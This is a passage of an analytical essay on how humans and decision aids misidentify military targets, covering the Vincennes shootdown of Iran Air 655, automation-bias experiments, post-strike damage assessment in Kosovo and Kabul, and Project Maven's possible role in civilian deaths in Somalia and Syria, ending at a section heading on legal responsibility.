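The F-14 label came from the ship's IFF equipment. Civil and military aircraft both reply to IFF queries in Mode 3, but only military aircraft reply in Mode 2. As flight 655 took off, an operator selected it on a console that received replies from one small area, which did not move with the aircraft. For almost 90 seconds, the airliner flew towards the ship while the console still covered the area near the airport. The console then picked up a Mode 2 code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

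The operator mistakenly attributed the code to the departing aircraft and announced a possible F-14 over the ship's voice circuit. Sensor fusion can produce the same kind of association error, but here the operator made it; Aegis had matched only the Mode 3 code to the airliner's track. Another crew member queried the aircraft again and received only Mode 3, but this did little to rule out an F-14 because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3.

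The base rate favoured an airliner. Bandar Abbas had ten scheduled airline departures that day, while Fogarty's list of F-14 patrols from the airport has eight entries for the previous eight days. The gunfight made a fighter more likely than usual, but probably not ten times more likely. A genuine Mode 2 reply would have outweighed the base rate, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped to send one. The crew's conclusion would have been reasonable if the code had come from the aircraft they were watching.

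Past encounters were a poor guide because they made airliners look much rarer than they were. US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the previous month, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, but the ships challenged only aircraft that had already worried someone. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through a single control centre in the region in one week that July.

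The crew had other chances to correct the label. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's history office, reports that a sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. The flight had left 27 minutes late, the room was dark, and Iran and Dubai were in different time zones. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but another operator had already labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen.

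### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

The four large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. The officers had to read it from a smaller display and remember the previous reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Starting when the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer who coordinated the air picture repeatedly reported that it was descending. The captain's main air-defence adviser, who told the inquiry "I had no reason to doubt them," passed these reports on without checking the console display, which would have shown the altitude increasing.

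The table compares the tapes with what crew members remembered afterwards.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft and 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and 7,800 ft |

Nobody has established why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. Fogarty, advised by Navy medical specialists, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. The report also offers a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out distances and listeners took them for altitudes. This fits the account of General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report. He wrote that the reported descent was 1,000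 feet per mile, which is what anyone who mistook "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet would have heard.

The track numbers may also have misled the crew. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, and the system then changed its number to 4131, which came from the nearby frigate USS *Sides*. Cox writes that the computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain then asked about 4474, he was told "descending, speed 450 knots", which was correct for the jet.

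*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) treats the swapped track numbers as one of several unproven explanations. The tapes support part of this explanation. About two minutes before the missiles hit, a crew member called up track number 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the speed of the aircraft it had shot down as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, but a crew member could still have asked about the airliner by its old number, 4474.

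The swap explains the altitudes people remembered less well. The distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the crew member called it up, but several people remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty notes that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, so some of these memories may date from after the shooting. The Navy did not record conversations on the ship's internal circuits, and the inquiry could not recover what the captain and the senior advisers had selected on their consoles.

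Roberts also reports an objection to the stress explanation. Five people at five consoles described a descent, and according to the captain's memoir, the medical team's draft report called it "highly implausible" that all five had misperceived the data in the same way. The strength of this objection depends on whether each of them read the altitude separately. They shared voice circuits on which the petty officer was reporting a descent, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it was unclear whether they had reached their conclusions independently. Their agreement may therefore be little stronger as evidence than a single report.

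The Navy's reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably didn't settle the decision, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was heading straight for the ship and not answering warnings. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

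The captain of the *Sides* had less advanced equipment than the *Vincennes* but noticed the aircraft's steady climb and the absence of fighter radar signals, and judged it to be an airliner. The captain did not pass this on, assuming that the *Vincennes* had the better picture. The judgement was easier to make on the *Sides*, which was not in a gunfight and did not have the aircraft flying towards it, but it shows that the available data were good enough to identify the aircraft correctly.

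Crowe wrote that the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore overstates what the system did when it says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. This means the *Vincennes* is not a clear case of algorithm aversion. It also differs from the Patriot losses of 2003, where the software's classification was wrong and the crew followed it.

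### Displays designed after the shooting

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF console's listening area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending and to separate crucial information from the rest. These changes would have addressed known errors, but the proposals were untested.

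The Navy also started a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers made several kinds of error in simulations with the displays then in use. The officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever new information arrived. These errors closely resemble those on the *Vincennes*, which suggests that its crew was not unusually prone to them.

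In a study of how officers work out what is happening, the officers matched what they saw to something familiar in 87 per cent of cases and constructed a new explanation in 12 per cent. Matching is quick, but it goes wrong when an airliner shares a few features with an expected attacker. The researchers therefore designed a display that made existing data easier to compare and left the decision to the officers.

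One panel plots an aircraft's past altitude and distance as a line, so nobody has to remember the earlier numbers. Elsewhere, a small arrow shows whether the aircraft is climbing. Another panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with any assumptions the officer must make to accept it. For flight 655, the evidence against "F-14" could have included the steady climb, the position inside an air corridor and the lack of fighter radar signals.

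Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight expert Navy teams. Each team worked through two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with the display and two without it, all involving many ambiguous aircraft and little time. With the display, the teams needed significantly fewer conversations to clarify what was happening. They also identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

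This evidence is among the most relevant available because the participants were experienced officers working in teams. But eight teams are a small sample, and the researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately. The gains came from the display as a whole, so they do not prove that the altitude arrow or the list of evidence would have prevented the shooting. Expert designers can also be wrong about what will help. The tested version included a panel that compared each aircraft with templates of known threats, which the designers dropped because the officers did not like it or use it as intended.

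### Displayed facts and recommended actions

The TADMUS display gave officers facts, but many newer systems recommend an action. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared the two approaches. Eighteen participants matched friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated sensor-to-shooter task. One aid only displayed relevant information. Three others supported the decision itself, up to recommending a particular choice. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

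When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell more with the decision aids than with the information aid. With the less reliable aids, mistakes by either type reduced accuracy. A likely explanation for the larger drop with usually reliable decision aids is that a display of distances and positions leaves users to make the comparison themselves, so they have a chance to notice an error. A recommendation lets them skip that step, and they are more tempted to skip it when the aid has usually been right.

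A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found a similar pattern across earlier research. People made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently highly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more reliable aid still makes fewer mistakes for people to miss, but raising the software's accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent may not reduce errors in the final decisions as much as it reduces the software's own errors.

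Telling people how reliable an aid is can help. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 participants decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. The aid queried each soldier's transponder, a device that answers automatically. A reply identified the soldier as a friend. If the aid received no reply, it gave the message "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder had failed. The reliability of that message varied, and the researchers told only half of the participants how reliable it was.

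Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when it changed. In both groups, reliance on the aid was related to how much people said they trusted it, but not to how reliable they believed it was. Displaying a reliability figure may therefore have less effect than designers expect unless it also changes how much people trust the system. The sample was small, but the problem is realistic because the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews also had to interpret a missing reply.

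### Nine countries and West Point

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. They were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Participants could then change their answer.

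The figures for AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to check the advice.

| Measure | Public, 25 or under | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Answers changed after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Wrong AI advice that participants followed (adjusted for background) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
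| Rounds with AI advice in which participants did not switch after correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The paper also gives lower rates, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public, but these appear to count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those with correct advice. The adjusted figures are a better measure of how people respond to wrong advice. The cadets' adjusted figure is less precise than the public's because it is based on 20 mistakes, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

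Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The figures don't support this well. If about half of the advice was correct, as the design implies, 45 per cent of all rounds is about 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. People would have switched after a tenth of the correct recommendations, but after nearly a fifth of the wrong ones in the public sample. More likely, many of those who didn't switch had already given the right answer. The experiment may therefore have found much less aversion than the paper reports.

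There were only two possible answers, and the advice was right about as often as a coin toss, though participants couldn't know this. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a "well-tested" adviser. This is sensible in most situations, but here the description was unrelated to accuracy. The result shows that cadets pay attention to statements about testing, so a statement that is out of date or covers the wrong conditions could mislead them.

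### What experience explains

Overreliance on AI does not simply decrease with experience. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little relied on it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding.

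The cadets scored higher than the public on knowledge of AI and experience with it. They were more likely both to see beneficial uses for AI and to worry about its dangers. The share of the public who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while among the cadets the share who disagreed was 7 points larger.

That seems to support training, but the statistical analysis is less clear. Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for which group a person belonged to, differences in AI background had no significant effect on following wrong advice. The cadets' advantage could therefore come from another difference between the groups. Most notably, the public got only 52 per cent of the practice answers right, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to reject wrong advice, because they cannot do the task well enough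 to see that it is wrong.

The gap remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not fully explain it. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years later, were all in one country, and received a small course credit for it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. A direct test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on how such systems fail, then compare them with the rest.

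These results show that overreliance occurs among educated young people, including future officers, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it occurs on a command staff. An officer who has used a system for months has usually seen it give correct advice, while the survey's adviser was wrong half the time. Officers can also ask for another image or consult a colleague, but they may be tired, under attack or ordered to hurry. Because these differences could raise or lower overreliance, the cadets' 8.3 per cent could be too high or too low for a real headquarters.

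The survey also measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not measure omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gives no warning. Any staff who expected Maven to flag old data before the Minab strike would have made an omission error. These errors may be harder to prevent because there is no message on the screen to question.

### Displays of uncertainty

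A display can show how uncertain a track is, for example by drawing a larger circle around a doubtful position or listing the probabilities of several identities. *Effects of Visualizing Uncertainty on Decision-Making in a Target Identification Scenario* (Riveiro and colleagues, 2014) tested this with experienced air-defence operators. Operators who saw the uncertainty of the sensor data needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification than those who did not. They also gave aircraft lower priority and labelled fewer of them hostile or suspect.

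A plausible reason is that operators who cannot tell good data from bad treat every doubtful aircraft as a possible threat. This puts civilians at risk, as it did the passengers of flight 655, even though it may feel safe to the operator. The experiment measured identifications in a simulation and did not test whether displaying uncertainty would still help if the displayed uncertainty was wrong. When a Kalman filter has switched to the wrong vehicle, the display still shows a small uncertainty circle, which would give the operator a reason to be more confident in a mistake.

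The evidence that explanations of a model's output help users is weaker. A heatmap, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. Suppose software labels a fishing boat as a military patrol boat, and the heatmap highlights the wake behind it. An analyst could see that the label rests on a feature that both kinds of boat share. If the heatmap highlighted the deck instead, the analyst would know that the deck influenced the label, but not whether the software had mistaken a net winch for a gun.

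A heatmap can therefore help expose some bad reasons for a label, but a sensible-looking heatmap doesn't show that the label is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs for reducing automation bias make users engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An analyst who has to write down which features identify the patrol boat before seeing the software's label would probably learn more than one who only looks at a heatmap. This is also a proposal, and it would take longer for each image.

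### When a reviewer catches an error

A reviewer can catch a machine's error only with evidence that doesn't contain the same error. The survey participants had a picture that could contradict the advice. An officer who sees only the database entry that the software used can't tell if the entry is wrong. On the *Vincennes*, the altitude display was independent of the shouted reports, but the adviser did not look at it. Recording a judgement before seeing the recommendation also keeps a review independent, because the reviewer can't unconsciously adjust that judgement to agree.

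How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer has to find. The *Vincennes* crew had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. That was enough time to glance at the altitude display, which would have taken a second or two, but not to resolve every doubt about the aircraft. A well-designed display can make a short review useful by putting the most informative fact where the decision-maker is already looking, but it helps much less when the problem is an outdated database entry.

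Reviewers also need to know when the system fails, because they cannot work out from an overall accuracy figure which recommendation to doubt. Fogarty recommended that the Navy review its training so that operators knew the strengths and weaknesses of the IFF console's settings. An operator who remembered that the listening area did not follow the aircraft would have had a specific reason to doubt the Mode 2 code, and could have moved the area and queried the aircraft again. Similarly, people reviewing the output of an image recognition system need to know which conditions its training images covered.

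Even a good reviewer will reject some correct recommendations. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of correct ones. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 recommended targets.

| Wrong recommendations among 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Rejections that are justified | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 |
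| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% | 2 |

With the better system, about six in seven of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. A commander who noticed this might tell reviewers to defer to the software, which would raise the number of wrong targets approved from two to ten. Commanders would do better to treat an objection as a request for a second look than as a veto.

Some overreliance comes from orders rather than individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. Applying this to Israel's Lavender system, they think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. This conflicts with the account of the officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target,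 and neither account comes with records that would settle the matter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, training individual reviewers would have done little, because a reviewer who followed the rules would still have approved doubtful targets.

An objection and the evidence for it also have to reach the person who decides. An officer on the *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft might be commercial and got a raised hand in reply, and the captain of the *Sides* did not radio the correct assessment. Either message might have prompted someone to read the altitude again. A commander can encourage objections by requiring one named person to argue for the most likely innocent explanation before a strike. For flight 655, that person would only have needed to ask whether the aircraft was climbing.

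## How mistakes are discovered after a strike, and what the records show

A wrong target that gets past every reviewer can still be discovered after the strike. If it is, the staff can correct the target database and the developers can correct the software. Otherwise the strike is recorded as a success, and the same mistake can happen again.

### What images show after a strike

Suppose a missile hits the vehicle in the valley. The aircraft's camera films the explosion, and a drone or satellite photographs the site later. These images can confirm the hit and show how badly the vehicle burned. They may not show whether it was a launcher, since a fire can destroy the launch tubes that distinguish a launcher from a lorry, and they can't show whether the people inside were soldiers. Roofs hide people before and after a strike. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study from the US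 research organisation CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) mention confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting, and warn armed forces not to assume that civilians have fled.

An assessment after a strike can repeat the original mistake. If a burnt lorry and a burnt launcher look alike from above, a photograph of the wreck doesn't make either one more likely, but an analyst who already believes the vehicle was a launcher will probably record a destroyed launcher. A review of all the images and intelligence might correct the mistake, but nobody had ordered one for the Minab strike by early July 2026.

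A wrong strike record misleads the planners of the next attack, and it can also cause errors in the software if developers train it on strike footage. If 100 of 1,000 records labelled "launcher" really show lorries, and investigators find and correct only ten of them, the model is trained on 90 lorries labelled as launchers. If developers also test the model on these records, one that recognised every vehicle correctly would score only 91 per cent, because 90 of the labels are wrong.

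Before a strike, armed forces also use statistical models to estimate how many civilians it will harm. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, nobody calibrates these models with the results of real strikes.

### Mistakes that nobody investigates

Armed forces mostly look for mistakes in strikes where someone has alleged one. If 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, outsiders report 30 of those 100, and the military accepts ten of those reports, its recorded error rate will be 1 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. A critic who studied only the 30 reported strikes would get an equally misleading rate of 100 per cent.

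A random sample of all strikes, including those that nobody has complained about, would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If investigators examined 200 strikes and found ten mistakes, the estimated rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 per cent. They would need witnesses or access to the sites, which are often impossible to get during a war, but they could examine at least part of the sample after it ends.

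Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from US actions in the country since 2007 at 91 to 167, while the US military has confirmed five. A military document obtained by The Intercept (2019) shows that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian harm in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. Either count could be wrong. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which may list a dead fighter as a civilian, and The Intercept's evidence suggests that the command may have been classifying all men of military age killed in strikes as combatants.

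The command announced that a strike on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists". Pulitzer Center's *Civilian Harm* (2023) reports that the dead included a 22-year-old woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and her four-year-old daughter, who had caught a ride with some men to visit relatives. An internal review, cited in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023), found that analysts felt pressure to strike quickly and disagreed about who was in the vehicle, a disagreement the announcement did not mention.

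*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia in 2025. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has accepted killing that many civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025. A random sample of strikes could easily miss two like these and badly underestimate the deaths, so investigators would also need to examine every strike that may have killed many people.

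### Destroyed tanks in Kosovo

During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslav tanks and guns from high altitude. When the Yugoslav army withdrew in June, NATO troops entered Kosovo and could compare the pilots' claims with what they found on the ground.

| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450 |
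| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| US Air Force ground survey, as reported by Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The ground survey also found evidence for only 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes, or about 8 per cent, according to Democracy Now!'s summary of the Newsweek report. The Air Force had not published the survey.

These counts measure different things. NATO's 93 covers tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery mounted on vehicles), including damaged ones. The British government told Parliament that the wrecks of 26 of them, 14 tanks and 12 guns, were still in Kosovo when NATO arrived (Hansard, 2000). Newsweek's figure of 14 therefore matches NATO's count of tank wrecks, and the dispute is about the other 67 vehicles.

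NATO's case for those 67 rests on other evidence and on what armies usually do with damaged vehicles. In the 1991 Gulf War, analysts accepted a pilot's claim if gun-camera video or other images supported it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* says that the 200-person team for Kosovo applied tougher criteria. General John Corley, who led the team, told reporters that armies routinely clear the battlefield after a fight and take damaged vehicles away for spares or repair, according to The Independent. The team left out 60 claimed tank hits that it could not confirm. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in the same magazine as *True Blue*, argues that most of these hits were probably real and that the count was, if anything, too low.

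The withdrawal provides a separate check. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in its first stage alone. US leaders had put the number of tanks in Kosovo at about 300. If both figures are right, at most about 50 tanks were missing, far below the Pentagon's estimate of 120. NATO's figure of 93 is harder to test this way because it includes guns and vehicles that crews may have repaired. The Yugoslav commander admitted to losing 13 tanks. He had an obvious reason to give a low number, but his figure is only one below the number of tank wrecks.

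Decoys account for some of the false claims. Yugoslav troops built fake tanks from black logs on old lorry wheels, which looked real from the air. According to a later report in The Independent, they also protected a bridge by building a fake one from plastic sheeting 300 metres away, and NATO "destroyed" the fake many times. NATO's review identified nine decoys among the claimed tanks. The true number may be higher, because a burnt pile of logs is hard to recognise weeks later. Each of these hits would have looked like a success on camera, so software trained on the pilots' confirmed hits would have learned to recognise logs as tanks.

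The losses were at least as high as the number of wrecks, and the June estimate was clearly too high. Nobody has established how many of the 67 vehicles without wrecks NATO hit.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard. The military said it had stopped a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, who was about to attack the airport. It cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. No public account describes AI picking the target.

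The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker for a US charity. The strike killed ten civilians, as many as seven of them children (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *"Mistakes" in War*). The New York Times interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives and obtained security-camera footage from the charity's office, which showed him loading containers of water into the car. Reporters who visited the courtyard found no sign of a large second explosion. On 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, called the strike a "tragic mistake".

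Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported on the strike in November. He found no violation of the law but identified mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Intelligence had warned of a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. People who expected a bomber took the driver's stops and the containers as signs of an attack, although an aid worker running errands would have made similar stops and might well have carried containers. The military watched the car for about eight hours, but much of that footage did little to show which explanation was right.

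Said also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias in the teams that order strikes.

The journalists in this case had video, witnesses and a site they could visit within days. If the strike had hit a remote village without cameras, the military's first account might not have been corrected.

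### The van at Barisha

During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, the US military struck a van near Barisha, Syria. Maven's software had reportedly detected the van after human observers missed it. The military took a second explosion after the strike as a sign of weapons. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says he and two friends had been working at an olive press.

McKenzie, who commanded the raid, did not mention the van until a reporter asked about it, then said it had "displayed hostile intent". According to Michigan Public (2020), a Pentagon official said the department learned only from the US broadcaster NPR that the raid might have harmed civilians. The military's review in 2020 concluded that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. Central Command judged the allegation not credible and did not order a formal investigation.

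Michigan Public's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes a redacted copy of the file, which NPR obtained after suing for it. The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 24 kilometres per hour, that gave the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot had taken the second explosion as a sign of weapons on board, but the review could not establish what had exploded. An official's email also contradicted early claims that someone had fired from the van.

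An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with whatever intelligence showed that the men were fighters. Central Command later said it had no record that anyone had produced one. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. Receipts held by the Zomia Center, which supports civilian victims, show that he took olives to a press in the days before the strike.

This evidence favours Barakat's account. The only evidence in the unredacted parts of the file that the men were fighters is the troops' judgement in the few moments before they fired, although the redacted parts may contain more. The Pentagon opened a new investigation in 2024 (Connecticut Public, 2024). *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has never released the results.

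Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) suggests that such disclosures can take so long because US assessments of civilian harm do not examine the technology used to select targets, which Airwars found after reviewing hundreds of them.

The same investigation covers the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024. US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said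 the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. If the second answer is correct, the military could not calculate an error rate for strikes that used Maven, even by investigating every death.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi compared US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software arrived there. The same information is missing here, so the comparison uses Airwars' records, which combine official statements, local and international news, social media posts and military documents. The table shows the figures as Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them. The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

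| Measure | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from the higher average per strike.

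The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. The fractions in the table correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes before Maven and 31 of 153 after. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear roughly one time in four. The figures are compatible with anything from a modest drop in risk to a doubling.

The rules for strikes changed too. Before 2017, officers needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened those rules. The administration also let less senior officers approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. Most of the "before" period therefore had stricter rules than the "after" period. A comparison starting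 in April 2017 would be fairer, but the nine months before Maven may include too few strikes to show much.

Maven could have increased the number of strikes even without a change in the rules, since its purpose was to find more targets and process them faster. Shabibi notes this but can't separate Maven's effect from that of a rule change, because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Some of the 153 strikes may not have involved it. A different organisation gathered the data from before 2019, so changes in record-keeping are another possible cause of the increase.

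Manson's book reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. The models may have been more accurate in Somalia, because the developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. When asked about the findings, Palantir said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no figures.

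### The case that AI could reduce civilian harm

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, called the Barisha strike a misidentification and believes that AI could prevent some strikes of this kind. CNA's researchers have analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. In about half of the cases, US forces in Afghanistan had mistaken the civilians themselves for the target, though they had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine military target. A more precise weapon doesn't prevent these deaths, because it is aimed at the civilians.

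Lewis and Ilachinski propose several narrow uses for recognition software. It could watch the area around a target and alert the operator when someone enters it, since operators often zoom in just before a strike and lose sight of the surroundings. It could compare newer images with those used to estimate civilian harm, which might reveal extra cars outside a house. It could also warn that a drone has started following a different vehicle, or point out a red cross on a roof. Australia's armed forces have tested software that recognizes such symbols in field experiments.

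In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year after commanders changed their procedures in response to CNA's analysis, and it kept falling. In January 2011, the analysts noticed that the share of operations harming civilians was rising, and that share fell again after headquarters made changes. These results show that armed forces can reduce civilian harm once they know its causes. Because people did the analysis, the results support careful tracking of harm more than the use of AI.

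Lewis and Ilachinski also consider what AI might have changed in Kabul. An alert about people entering the courtyard might have delayed the launch, and the child on the video suggests that there was someone to detect. But the alert would not have corrected the belief that the driver was a bomber. A system that recognised the charity's office as an aid organisation might have corrected it, because an aid worker is much more likely than a terrorist to visit such an office. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that US targeting procedures treated visits to suspicious places as evidence but had no equivalent process for visits to innocent places.

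Once a mistake is known, it is easy to choose software that would have helped prevent it. A fair test would run the same software on stored footage of many strikes, including those with no known civilian harm, and measure how often and how early it raised an alert, and how often it was wrong. If it interrupted every second strike without good reason, operators would learn to ignore it.

Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed force acquiring such tools mainly to protect civilians, and called the will to do so uncertain. A Lawfare article written after the Minab strike similarly blames the Pentagon's targeting process rather than AI, and argues that the military already has the tools to reduce harm.

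Finding out whether AI reduces harm in combat would require recording, for every strike, which software the staff used, what it displayed and which rules applied. Investigators who did not know which strikes had used AI would then have to examine a random sample. If one strike in five harms civilians and the software halves that rate, a study would need about 200 strikes with the software and 200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 20 to 15 per cent, would take about 900 of each, far more than the 217 in the Somalia comparison.

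The war with Iran had enough strikes for a comparison, but Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of them, so there are almost no strikes without Maven to compare them with. The military could still test individual functions. For instance, it could give the alert about approaching civilians to a randomly chosen half of its strike teams before giving it to the rest.

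## Who answers for bad information

Investigators who know why a strike went wrong still have to decide who was at fault. That depends on what the law required people to find out before they attacked.

### Verification, doubt and the reasonable commander

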